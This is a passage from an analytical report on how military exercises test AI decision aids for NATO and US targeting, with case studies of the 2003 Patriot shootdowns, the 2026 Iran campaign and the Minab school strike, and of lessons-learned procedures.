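Controllers can restore the delays and restrictions on sharing by giving fictional reports fictional release rules, modelled on real ones, and making the software enforce them. Real disclosure officers would handle requests at their normal speed. Evaluators could then detect leaks without exposing real secrets. They could measure how long releases take, how many reports reach the allies who need them in time, and how many reach someone who should not see them.

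National caveats need similar treatment. An officer playing the part of their own capital might reply in two minutes, while a real defence ministry might need six hours. Governments could provide officials to give these replies, and controllers could change a caveat halfway through the exercise to see whether the aid keeps recommending aircraft that are no longer allowed to fly.

A commander may object that following information-sharing rules takes time the staff should spend practising fighting. Organisers could enforce the rules for only one or two days, then compare those days with the rest to estimate roughly how much the rules hinder the staff. CSET's first recommendation is to build and calibrate confidence in AI decision aids. An exercise in which everyone can see all the information may build confidence, but it can't show how much confidence is justified when a coalition has to keep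 secrets from some of its members.

### What a successful connection proves

NATO has more experience testing whether systems exchange data. At an event such as the Coalition Warrior Interoperability Exercise (CWIX), where France planned to try its own command system, engineers can connect two nations' systems, send a message from one, and check that the other receives and reads it correctly. Failures are usually obvious, and engineers can often fix them and retest the same day.

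SAPIENT, a data protocol from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, makes such connections easier by giving radars, jammers and command systems from different manufacturers a common language. In August 2026, engineers used it to connect defences against drones at Baltic Trust, an exercise in Latvia with 650 participants from 24 nations. Eurasia Review's *NATO Exercise Highlights Integration Of Counter-Drone Systems* reports that SAPIENT had linked more than 70 systems in earlier NATO trials, some as soon as they were plugged in. SAPIENT is still going through NATO's multi-year process to become an alliance standard.

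Engineers would have to build 2,415 interfaces to connect each of 70 systems directly to every other, but with a common protocol each system needs only one. The linked systems in the Latvian exercise also did more than exchange messages. Ola Timmers, a software engineer at NATO's communications agency, said the team could now complete a full task cycle in one go, meaning the linked equipment could work through a whole counter-drone task.

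A protocol can transmit a message correctly and the message can still mislead the person who reads it. Suppose two radars each report drones with 70% confidence. Seven in ten such reports from the first radar turn out to be drones, but only five in ten from the second, because its manufacturer calibrated the score badly. If a staff acts on every report at 70% or above, it will chase 30 false targets per 100 of these reports from the first radar and 50 from the second.

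Officers from different nations may also interpret the same display differently. Six vehicles near a bridge might look like preparation for an attack to officers who expect one, and like a supply stop to officers whose country views the enemy differently. To measure this, organisers could show the same display to officers from several nations, separately, and ask what the enemy is doing and how sure they are. They would need to compare how often pairs of officers from the same nation agree with how often pairs from different nations do. If same-nation pairs agree 80% of the time and mixed pairs 70%, nationality accounts for at most ten percentage points of the disagreement.

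Interpretation matters more when an aid helps to plan a campaign than when it helps to defend against drones, because staffs can settle most of the response to drones in advance. A good result at Baltic Trust is therefore weak evidence that allies would plan a campaign well together.

NATO is also trying to use AI itself to connect command systems. *Destroying 9 million drones a year* (Cazalet, 2026) describes two weeks of trials in Latvia that October, covering networks, targeting and counter-drone defence. The targeting trials aimed to create a shared picture across nations and give commanders "timely, trusted, and traceable options". Admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads NATO's Allied Command Transformation, insisted that the event was not an arms show, though he had invited venture capitalists so that companies could find backers there. The investors' presence may speed up development, but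 it also gives companies a reason to avoid conditions in which their links might fail.

An AI converter that translates messages between national systems could fail less visibly than one that follows fixed rules. Suppose one country's system labels a vehicle "friend", "neutral", "suspect" or "hostile", and another has only "friend", "unknown" and "hostile". A fixed converter needs a written rule for "suspect", which both countries can inspect. An AI converter might choose "unknown" in one case and "hostile" in the next, and both messages would pass a format check. Testers should send many reports with known meanings through the converter and count how many change meaning. The National Interest's *Shared Responsibility* raises the wider problem of how coalitions will manage decisions when nations' AI systems pass outputs to one another.

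### Lin-Greenberg's warning

In *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, Lin-Greenberg (2020) argues that AI could strain an alliance's operations and decision-making. Some allies have technology companies, money and skilled officials, while others are still replacing Cold War equipment. If AI becomes essential in combat, the better-equipped allies will have to do more of the work and may resent it. He compares this to the 1999 Kosovo air war, when many NATO members had few precision weapons and a small number of allies carried out most of the campaign.

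The next difficulty is sharing data. Allies usually share finished intelligence, such as a briefing that leaves out how they got the information. But building and running AI may require raw images and intercepts in much larger quantities, and these can reveal what a country's sensors can and can't do. Allies also fear that others will misuse what they share. Lin-Greenberg notes that Turkey may have used intelligence meant for the campaign against Islamic State to target Kurdish forces in Syria. An enemy can also try to corrupt the shared data by attacking whichever ally protects it least.

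AI could also leave governments less time to consult. An aid may find a missile launcher that will move within minutes, while the allies disagree about whether to strike it. Allies may also trust the aid to different degrees. Lin-Greenberg cites a 2018 survey in which 13% of respondents in Japan trusted AI, compared with 21% in Canada, 25% in the United States, 40% in Poland and 43% in Turkey. Enemies could add to the mistrust with fake orders or fake videos of allied leaders. Lin-Greenberg thought allies could overcome these obstacles, partly through formal agreements on sharing data.

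NATO has since adopted a shared aid faster than this argument might suggest. Security accreditation can take 18 months on US networks, according to CSET, but NATO's Maven got its initial accreditation in six months and full approval in a year. SIGNAL Media reports that an eight-person team led by two US Army officers did much of the work of bringing it into use. Because NATO bought the system for its operational command, a small ally's officers at that command's headquarters can use the same software as the Americans there. That partly answers Lin-Greenberg's concern about unequal resources, but the allies remain unequal at home. Lynch observes that some members already use AI to process satellite images while others are only beginning to consider basic questions about it.

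The concern about data has held up better. On 25 November 2026, five months after NATO declared its Maven technically ready, Vandier said that the alliance already had the technology but could not share classified data at scale. Adevărul's *NATO mizează pe inteligența artificială pentru a conecta sistemele de armament* also reports that he proposed having AI mask the sensitive parts so that allies pass on only what an operation needs. Such a tool would be a disclosure aid and could make both of the errors described earlier. In 2024, CSIS's *Calibrating NATO’s Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support* had already named data-sharing as an obstacle and noted that NATO can't enforce AI standards on its members.

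Nobody has published a good test of whether AI leaves allies too little time to consult. Suppose staff work takes two hours and consultation with national governments takes one. If an aid cuts the staff work to three minutes, the total falls from three hours to 63 minutes, nearly all of it consultation. The governments are no slower than before, but they now look like the cause of the delay and may come under pressure to approve whole classes of targets in advance. An exercise could measure this by recording how long each government takes to answer, how often it asks a question before approving, and whether it asks fewer questions as the aid gets faster.

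The evidence on deliberate interference is also thin. The Atlantic Council, working with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, concluded that military AI creates no fundamentally new kind of vulnerability. But the Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* warns that once the alliance depends on such systems, interference with their data, models or computers could impair its ability to see, decide and act. This supports Lin-Greenberg's argument about consequences. Controllers could plant false reports in one national feed to test whether one ally's corrupted data would spread through NATO's Maven.

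NATO is also the easiest case for sharing an aid. Lin-Greenberg expected more trouble in loose coalitions than in formal alliances, and CSET considers NATO uniquely well placed to adopt these systems. *In applying AI to military decision-making, the IP4 should learn from NATO* (Probasco, Mayo and Kahn, CSET, 2026) suggests that Australia, Japan, South Korea and New Zealand can learn from NATO's example. Those four have no joint command comparable to NATO's, so they would have to settle questions of ownership and access that NATO's existing institutions could handle. NATO's speed is therefore good evidence that an established alliance can buy and accredit a shared aid quickly, but weak evidence that a coalition formed during a crisis could do the same.

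### One shared platform or several linked ones

Mistrust of the suppliers has also grown. CSET describes a political backlash in allied countries over deals with US technology companies, including Palantir. Recent US government actions against Anthropic have added to doubts about whether American suppliers are reliable, and Anthropic's Claude model ran inside Maven during the 2026 war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks. Allies are also less certain of American support, and some now want "sovereign AI" they control themselves. The German Marshall Fund (2026) sees governments on both sides of the Atlantic reasserting sovereignty.

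Concerns differ by country. AFCEA reports that General Patrick Justel of the French Army asked whether France should "adopt Maven blindly" or look for alternatives, and that Britain is reviewing Palantir's contract with its health service because of privacy concerns. Colonel Arnel David of Task Force Maven thinks the coverage is unfairly negative and argues that NATO now has the alliance's most advanced platform for controlling access by user identity. Such controls can stop a Belgian officer from opening a file that only Americans may read, but they do not help if the supplier raises its price or the supplier's government orders it to stop providing the service. Vandier, who wants NATO to adopt AI quickly, called keeping secret information in a commercial cloud a major problem.

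The case for one shared platform is mostly practical. NATO's 32 members form 496 pairs, and any pair using different systems may misunderstand each other. With a shared platform, officers can learn one tool and use it at any headquarters that has it, engineers can fix a fault once for everyone, and evaluators can use a single log of what every nation saw. At the announcement of Maven's technical readiness, Ambassador Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, NATO's senior official for digital policy, argued that allies can share data under common standards "while respecting national sovereignty", according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre.

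Several linked systems would let each country keep its secrets on its own computers and choose its own supplier. If one company failed or withdrew, the other allies could carry on. Many armed forces are developing their own AI anyway. In an article summarised by CNAS (2025), Becca Wasser and Josh Wallin therefore stress the need to make these systems work together. A country that built a poor system out of national pride would lose some of these benefits, and its allies would be affected too.

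Linked systems can also expose each other's errors. Suppose two national models each judge correctly 90% of the time whether a vehicle is military or civilian, and their errors are independent. They will agree in 82% of cases, and almost 99% of those shared judgments will be right. In the other 18%, they will disagree and an analyst will have to check. A single shared model with the same accuracy would be wrong in 10% of cases, with no second judgment to signal a possible error. Lynch's two conflicting reports are a nuisance for the commander, but they show that at least one model has made a mistake.

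This advantage depends on the systems making independent errors, and systems from different countries may not. If two countries buy models from the same company, or train them on the same commercial satellite images, the models may make the same mistakes. France's system might differ from Maven more than two national versions of Maven would differ from each other, but only a test on the same cases could show by how much.

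Allies could also combine the two approaches by sharing a data format, a log and the rules for releasing information, while using different models to interpret the data. This seems the better choice for target identification, where a second assessment could prevent a wrong strike. One shared aid is probably enough for scheduling fuel lorries, where the trouble caused by two conflicting plans would outweigh the benefit.

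An exercise could compare one shared aid with separate linked aids. Three national staffs would work through a set of problems with the shared aid, and three similar staffs would work through the same set with the linked aids. Controllers would plant equally difficult errors in both arrangements and record how many got past all three staffs and how long each group spent resolving contradictions. They would also switch off the main supplier's model for one shift, without notice, and record which decisions the staffs could still make.

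## Checking exercises against combat

Few wars have produced enough public evidence to check whether exercise results also apply in combat, but two cases allow a partial check. American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and US commanders used the Maven Smart System at scale against Iran in 2026.

### Two friendly aircraft

Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and showed the battery's crew a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. The crew queried the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which should reply automatically. They got no answer and fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator. The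 Patriot crew had complied with their rules of engagement, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF board of inquiry.

The board found eight contributory factors. The first was the classification rules. They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, which made them so broad that a Tornado coming in to land could meet them. The board thought the rules should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

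A working IFF reply would have prevented the misclassification. The Tornado's encrypted IFF mode had passed a check before engine start, but the board concluded that the equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted mode, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it, possibly because its communications were poor.

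Those communications were poor because the battery's own equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, so they lacked the wider air picture. The board thought a better picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

The Patriot crew also had only about a minute to decide. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

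On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, as The Register (2004) reports. This time the computer had misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. Narrower rules for anti-radiation missiles would therefore not have saved White. There is much less public evidence about his death than about the Tornado. The board's full report is classified, and its summary says that investigators often lacked the data to establish exact causes.

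### What exercises had shown, and what they could have shown

One of the failures had already appeared in exercises. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF mode performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in "many training exercises". Its members were puzzled that the problem had never received enough support to be fixed properly.

Exercises could not have been expected to produce the shootdowns themselves. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the two shootdowns amount to about one per 20,500 sorties. At that rate, an exercise with 500 sorties would have about a 2.4% chance of producing one or more. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is lower would take more than 61,000 sorties without a shootdown.

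But testers could have created several faults at once instead of waiting for them to coincide. They could have switched off a friendly aircraft's IFF, cut a battery's link to its headquarters, and flown the aircraft past the battery on a normal landing approach, with the crew firing only simulated missiles. If crews would fire at half of such aircraft, five independent attempts would have a 97% chance of revealing the problem.

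Simpler tests could probably have exposed most of the individual causes.

| Cause of the Tornado's loss | Test that could have exposed it |
|---|---|
| Broad classification rules | Run recorded flights of friendly aircraft, including landings, through Patriot's software |
| A hidden IFF fault | Cut each of the equipment's power supplies on the ground and see whether the cockpit warning comes on |
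| Missing IFF codes | Check that each battery can read a friendly aircraft's replies after it deploys |
| Training that favoured trust and speed | Add false alarms to crew drills and count how often crews fire |
| No wider air picture | Give the same tracks to connected and disconnected crews |
| Return routes that ignored the batteries | Plot the routes against the area each battery's missiles can reach |

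An exercise also needs a realistic ratio of friends to enemies. Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles during the war, amid those 41,000 friendly sorties. If the software had misclassified one friendly sortie in 1,000 as a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms and nine real ones, so 82% of its alarms would have been false. In a drill with 50 missiles and 50 friendly aircraft, the same software would raise a false alarm about once every 20 drills, and crews would learn that its alarms were nearly always right. The Defense Science Board similarly judged that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for Iraq.

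However, Patriot was good at its main job of shooting down missiles. Other sensors confirmed eight of the nine missile engagements as successes, and the ninth probably was one too. Giving operators more control might save a friendly aircraft but let a missile through during a heavier attack. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control anyway, because it expected future wars to mix missile and air defence.

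### Why Patriot still matters for AI

The Patriot of 2003 used programmed rules rather than machine learning. Engineers could read those rules, yet the Army still went to war with criteria that a landing Tornado could meet. The Cove, an Australian Army professional site, concludes that automatic systems work within the parameters people give them. A learned model has no comparable list of rules to check, and correcting it may mean retraining and retesting the whole model.

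Most of the other causes in the Patriot case had little to do with how the software worked. A headquarters with an AI aid can also lose its data links, and its officers can learn to trust the machine and have too little time to check its output. But the Patriot crew had a minute and believed that a missile was about to hit them, while targeting staffs usually have longer. The case therefore shows how such failures combine, but not how often they will occur with an AI aid.

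### Speed and volume in Operation Epic Fury

The United States began its air and missile campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. By 6 April it had struck more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day, according to the *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) from US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that CENTCOM used Anthropic's Claude model through Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

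Officials credited AI with much of the speed. CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that AI tools could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, though DefenseScoop notes that he did not identify the systems. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, was more specific, describing users identifying a target, choosing a course of action and acting on it in one system (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

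The largest claim comes from Palantir, which sells Maven. An opinion article in Rudaw quotes its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, as saying that targeting 1,000 sites took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003 and one person two weeks in 2026. That would be a 650- to 1,300-fold saving in labour, far more than the hundredfold saving claimed for Scarlet Dragon. The comparison probably leaves out much of the work, since analysts had been adding sites to US targeting databases for years. If one person processed 1,000 targets in two weeks, working 12 hours every day, each target got about ten minutes, which is enough time to look at an image but often too little to get an answer from another agency.

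Rudaw also cites a report that Maven's capacity rose from fewer than 100 targets a day to 5,000 after language models were added. The higher figure is nearly 15 times the number of targets the campaign struck on an average day. If it is right, the supply of targets no longer limited the number of strikes, and commanders could have given up some of that speed for more checking.

None of these figures shows how many nominations were wrong or how many of them people rejected. Air Force Times cites figures from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven's rate fell below 30%. The Pentagon has not published accuracy figures from the war, and the software has changed since 2024, so outsiders cannot tell whether the earlier results predicted Maven's accuracy over Iran. Even perfect object recognition would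 not have corrected the error behind the campaign's best-known strike.

### The school at Minab

On the first day, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Reported death tolls range from about 150 to 175, and most of the dead were children. More than 120 days later, there was still no final public accounting, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike that killed* (2026).

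A preliminary US military inquiry concluded that American forces were probably responsible and that the error came from outdated intelligence. As Just Security explains, the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the building a military target because it once belonged to a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite images show that Iran separated the school from the base between 2013 and 2016. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

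Staff had another chance to find the mistake. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* explains that intelligence officers are expected to check older targeting data against newer imagery. Three sources told CNN that senior officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

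Accounts conflict on AI's role. In March, officials told *The New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake and blamed human error. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. Klare writes that CENTCOM's preliminary assessment found the school had been on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but he still considers AI's role unclear.

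Bloomberg later reported that Pentagon investigators had found that over-reliance on AI was one contributing factor, along with faulty intelligence and old imagery. According to officials cited in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. After the attack, the company built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind targets.

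The New Indian Express notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. The narrower claim of over-reliance rests on officials' accounts of an unpublished investigation. If those accounts are right, staff treated the lack of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. This would be an error of omission, the kind of automation bias that the laboratory's aircraft task could not measure.

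An ordinary exercise would probably have missed it, because scenario writers usually build the target database for the event, and its entries match the simulated world unless someone plants an outdated one. Exercises may also have more people available to check the entries than real operations do. A lawmakers' letter from Rep. Crow's office (2026) cites reports that CENTCOM's staff for preventing civilian harm had fallen from more than ten people to one. An exercise with the full team would have overstated how much checking happened in the war.

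The Pentagon has not published its investigation. Members of Congress said a general from outside CENTCOM had submitted a first version in April, according to Egypt Independent, but the Pentagon described the work as ongoing six months later. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that officials planned to delay the report's release until after the elections. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that lawmakers asked in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. The Pentagon has not publicly answered either question.

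### Why combat is imperfect evidence

In a war, nobody has the controllers' record of what was at each location, so someone has to find out, often in territory the attacker can't reach. A destroyed school attracts journalists, but a strike on an empty warehouse that analysts mistook for a missile store may never come to light. Suppose 1% of the 13,000 targets were wrong, or 130 in all, and outsiders discovered one mistake in 20. The public would know of six or seven. A short list of known errors is therefore compatible with a wide range of error rates.

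Counting civilian deaths does not solve this, because the deaths have different causes. Rep. Crow's office lists two other incidents in Iran. The Pentagon denies responsibility for a strike in Lamerd that killed more than 20 people. At Kuhestak, five people died at a wedding when a US weapon reportedly missed a nearby communications complex. If that report is right, the staff may have identified the target correctly even though the weapon missed it.

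Even when outcomes are clear, there may be too few of them to show that the failure rate is low. If all nine Patriot engagements succeeded, the failure rate could still be as high as 28% by the clean-trial formula.

Secrecy makes the record harder to use, because it can hide both embarrassing failures and weaknesses an enemy could exploit. The Tornado inquiry shows how much investigators can learn when governments cooperate. The British board worked alongside the US Army's investigation, examined the wreckage and flight recorder, and had witness statements from both countries. It made 12 recommendations from one shootdown. The head of RAF Strike Command reviewed its work and added three more, including an IFF check after every take-off.

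Combat also has no comparison group. Nobody fought the same campaign against Iran without Maven, and the invasion of Iraq in 2003 involved a different enemy, different weapons and different aims. CENTCOM could compare targets that came through Maven with those that analysts prepared by hand. But staffs may choose to prepare the most sensitive targets by hand, and the two groups would then differ in difficulty as well as in method.

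The evidence can also go out of date quickly. The Pentagon barred Anthropic after a dispute over limits on Claude's use. By May it had cleared eight AI suppliers for its most secret networks. Kane and Chaudhry report that it wants to field new models within 30 days of release. Claude's record in the campaign is weak evidence of how a replacement would perform.

Better logs would make combat evidence more useful. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways call for the Pentagon to keep readable records of how an aid reached its output and to name a person accountable for each AI-assisted engagement. They also want a person to review each AI-generated target at every stage of targeting. If the logs included the targets that reviewers rejected, investigators could see which of the aid's errors people caught as well as which they missed.

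### What exercises should measure

Staff's ability to catch outdated records is probably the most valuable thing to measure. Controllers could plant 60 outdated entries among several hundred targets and leave the correct information in a database the aid can't reach. If staff caught 30, evaluators could put the true catch rate between 37% and 63%. They should then repeat it at the pace of an opening assault. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60% would take about 80 independent entries at each pace.

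Before play starts, evaluators should ask each cell who checks the age of the evidence behind a target. If the intelligence cell names the targeting cell and the targeting cell names the software, the evaluators have found a gap like the one reported at CENTCOM.

For systems that warn of attack, exercises should measure false alarms with a realistic ratio of friends to enemies. Evaluators should record both how often crews fire on friendly aircraft and how often they let real missiles through, because a crew could avoid the first error by never firing. Decision times matter only alongside those errors, since the Tornado might have survived if the Patriot crew had taken longer.

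Some runs should use the data links and staff numbers that a headquarters is likely to have in war. Comparing them with fully connected, fully staffed runs would show how much the results depend on favourable conditions.

Organisers should also retest faults recorded in earlier exercises. The Patriot system's IFF weakness had shown up many times in training and was still there when crews went to war, but recording it again would have done little good unless someone had the money and authority to fix it.

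## From exercise findings to doctrine, training and purchases

Armed forces use formal procedures to keep a known fault, such as Patriot's IFF weakness, from recurring in exercises and eventually killing someone. These procedures distinguish a lesson identified, which is a problem that staff have recorded and explained, from a lesson learned, which is a problem whose remedy the organisation has adopted and checked.

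### NATO's procedure

NATO's Joint Analysis and Lessons Learned Centre (JALLC) in Lisbon manages the alliance's lessons database (the portal) and trains the officers who use it. The table follows an invented finding through the steps in JALLC's *The NATO Lessons Learned Handbook* (2022). In this example, the aid nominates a warehouse as a weapons store during an exercise because of a three-year-old image.

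| Step | Who takes it | What they might do |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Anyone on the staff | Report that the aid used an old image and nobody noticed for two hours |
| Analysis | A lessons officer, with specialists | Find the root cause (the software drops image dates when it merges records, and no cell has the job of checking them), then propose a remedy and an owner |
| Endorsement | The headquarters that reported the problem | Review and accept the analysis, then send it to the proposed owner |
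| Decision | The proposed owner, or "tasking authority" | Approve the remedy and commit people and money to it |
| Remedy | The team that the owner appoints | Restore the dates to the display and give the intelligence cell the job of checking them |
| Validation | The owner | Plant old images in the next exercise and count how many the staff catch |

The problem becomes a lesson identified at endorsement and a lesson learned after validation. Staff then share it through the portal.

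A finding can easily be dropped at the decision step. Instead of approving a remedy, the owner may "note" the lesson, which acknowledges receipt without agreeing to anything. The portal then archives the lesson, and users can't retrieve it without help from JALLC's portal managers, so the next headquarters with the same problem may never learn that someone had already explained it.

Validation is also weaker than it sounds. JALLC asks for it only "when necessary", and under a definition it takes from NATO's directive, a lesson is learned once the owner has approved and carried out the remedy. That is enough for a simple correction, such as fixing a wrong telephone number. Remedies for a decision aid need to be tested, because staff may ignore the restored dates, and retraining a model to recognise one vehicle may make it worse at recognising another. JALLC suggests consulting an independent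 specialist when time allows, but NATO should require it for software that nominates targets.

In 2022, the Joint Warfare Centre had one officer and one civilian analyst to turn exercise observations into lessons, and both usually had other duties during an exercise. They merge and filter up to 200 observations into 30 to 40 lessons. Within 15 days of the exercise's end, they list the most important lessons that need an outside owner, and the commander or deputy then writes to each owner.

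Merging makes sense because one lesson backed by six observations is harder for an owner to dismiss than six separate complaints. But filtering may remove odd failures that happened only once, and evaluators need to count those to estimate how many kinds of failure remain undiscovered. The Centre could keep the full log for evaluators and send owners the short list.

Even a well-written lesson needs someone to act on it. A writer in Shephard Media's *Not forgotten* recalls that organisations did not always carry out the recommendations in long post-exercise reports, so the same "lessons" came up again.

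### Lessons from American experiments

The US Army has its own Center for Army Lessons Learned (CALL). An older CALL handbook lists the center's main sources as units in the field, after-action reports, observers in theatres of operations, visiting collection teams and operational records. Sharing lessons between services and commands is harder. GAO examined how well the Pentagon does this in its April 2025 audit of CJADC2.

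The audit took more than two years. GAO reviewed the Pentagon's plans and interviewed officials from the services and all 11 combatant commands, which run US military operations. It looked closely at the Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE), which the Pentagon's digital and AI office holds about every three months. The 12 held by then used live data on operational networks, so they were closer to real work than most exercises.

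GAO found that organisers of GIDE and similar experiments often gathered lessons but did not share them widely. The experiments also lacked common terms and guidance. Officials from XVIII Airborne Corps, which runs the Scarlet Dragon exercises, said that without written guidelines other organisations would struggle to copy their method. Other units might therefore spend months on a problem the corps had already solved.

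GAO recommended that the Pentagon create a framework to guide CJADC2 investments and track progress, set up a way to consolidate and share lessons from experiments and real operations, and identify and address the main obstacles. The Pentagon accepted the last two recommendations. It partly accepted the first, replying that its existing process for managing related programmes could serve this purpose as it matured, and GAO largely agreed.

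In late July 2026, GAO still listed all three recommendations as open, so the failure to share lessons still counted only as a "lesson identified" under NATO's definitions. Some work may have begun, but GAO had not confirmed that the Pentagon had carried out the recommendations.

### Four findings and where the trail stops

Two GIDE findings led to changes in how commands work. The first was that planners were collecting information separately from operations and logistics staff, then combining it in documents and slides to judge whether a course of action was feasible. The Pentagon's digital office connected two large data systems so that planners could see supply problems in a plan immediately and adjust it. GAO reports that some combatant commands have adopted the capability. Officials say it is faster and more precise, but there is no published comparison of its supply forecasts with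 what forces used.

The second finding concerned targeting. Central Command told GAO that tools demonstrated in a GIDE event had enabled it to identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours. Less than a year after GAO published this, the command was fighting Iran, so the experiment had therefore changed the headquarters before a war. But the tenfold figure measures volume, not errors. If the same people check ten times as many targets in the same hours, they have a tenth of the time for each.

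In a third case, NATO's Allied Air Command has been using lessons from STEADFAST DUEL 2025 to develop a future command-and-control concept, and it was still revising its arrangements a year after the exercise. NATO does not appear to have published the observations behind the concept, so outsiders can't tell whether NATO MSS influenced it.

The fourth is the US Air Force error in which software proposed an infrared-guided weapon for a target under cloud. Organisers said they would pay more attention to weather in the next sprint, but the simulation couldn't fully represent it and controllers announced some effects themselves.

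| Finding | Remedy | Adoption | Published check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planners combined operations and supply data by hand | Connected data systems | Some combatant commands | Officials' opinion |
| Central Command could process too few targets | Data-sharing and processing tools | Central Command | Volume only |
| Unpublished lessons from STEADFAST DUEL 2025 | A new command-and-control concept | Still in development | None |
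| Software ignored cloud | More attention to weather | Unclear | None that tested the fault |

No published change to doctrine, staff procedures or courses appears to have been attributed to trials of NATO MSS or NGC2. The trials have probably led to some changes anyway. The Joint Warfare Centre uses recent lessons when it trains headquarters, and NATO keeps one version of its lessons portal on a classified network. The Army has adjusted NGC2's equipment after feedback from soldiers, and changes to equipment are easier to trace than changes in how officers think.

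### What distorts the record

NATO has a good rule that staff should show a practice works better than other good practices before calling it a best practice. The three-minute decision at African Lion would fail this test because nobody timed the alternative.

XVIII Airborne Corps officials told GAO that 62 software updates over ten months had improved "software efficiency" by 600%, and GAO repeats the figure without defining it. The same officials said their targeting team had processed 55 targets a day in support of a real operation and could reach 5,000 a day in future with advanced AI. In 2026, press reports gave 5,000 a day as Maven's actual capacity. That figure may have been measured, but it matches the earlier forecast, so it is worth checking whether the forecast was reported as a result.

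Vendors can distort the record without hiding anything. Their engineers are often the only people who can explain a fault, and who pays for the fix depends on their explanation. In the warehouse example, the root cause could be the old image, the software that dropped its date, or the staff who didn't ask. A vendor has a reason to blame the image or the staff rather than the software. It may also recommend another of its own products as the fix. Officials from several organisations told GAO that they feared becoming locked in to one supplier, because the Pentagon's experiments relied on a particular company's AI software. A lessons officer should get the logs directly and have someone outside the company confirm the cause.

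Secrecy between allies can keep a lesson from being shared even when everyone wants to share it. GAO gives the example of Australia and Japan, which each have a data-sharing agreement with the United States but can't join the same data-sharing environment if they have no agreement with each other. A lesson that draws on both countries' data could be blocked for the same reason. An ally may also prefer not to report that its own officers followed bad advice.

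*Why Are Lessons Not Learned* (Garcia de Paredes, 2020) explains that many countries have their own lessons software with no common standard for exchanging data, so staff have to copy and paste. An officer in a hurry may copy the recommendation but leave out the version of the AI aid that was tested, and then nobody can tell whether the lesson still applies.

Decision aids also change faster than the lessons process works. At the corps' rate of 62 updates in ten months, or about one every five days, the software would change three times in the 15 days the Joint Warfare Centre has to produce its first list of lessons. It would change more than 70 times by the next exercise a year later, when staff could check the remedy. The lesson might describe a fault that no longer exists, or a remedy that a later update has undone.

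### Fixing the fault the same night

Many developers would say that putting engineers beside operators makes the formal process obsolete. An engineer who sees the aid drop an image's date can fix the fault before the next shift, so the staff don't have to write a letter or wait a year. The Air Force's sprints, GIDE and Scarlet Dragon all work roughly this way, and a committee would probably not have produced 62 useful updates in ten months.

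NATO's Joint Analysis and Lessons Learned Centre (JALLC) already accepts an abbreviated process for urgent problems. Staff look for the most likely cause, choose the remedy likely to produce the best outcome in the time available, and skip full validation if there is no time for it. They can also have several teams try different remedies at once. When the urgency passes, they must still record the problem and put it through the normal process.

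The last step matters because a quick repair helps only the people who get it. Another headquarters may be using a different version or may have built its own application with the same fault. Many lessons also have nothing to do with code, and an engineer can't decide overnight which cell should check the age of an image or persuade a government to release a report sooner.

Frequent repairs can also cause new faults. If each update had a 2% chance of breaking something, the chance that at least one of 62 updates did so would be 71%. Developers can catch many of these faults by turning each repaired failure into an automatic test. They would save the old image and the surrounding data, and check after every update that the aid still shows the date. These tests would also make lessons easier to share, since another headquarters could run them on its own version and see immediately whether it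 had the same problem.

Automatic tests work less well for faults in how people use the aid. Testing for those faults requires the staff to face a similar problem again, preferably one they don't recognise.

### What the Pentagon buys, and who checks it

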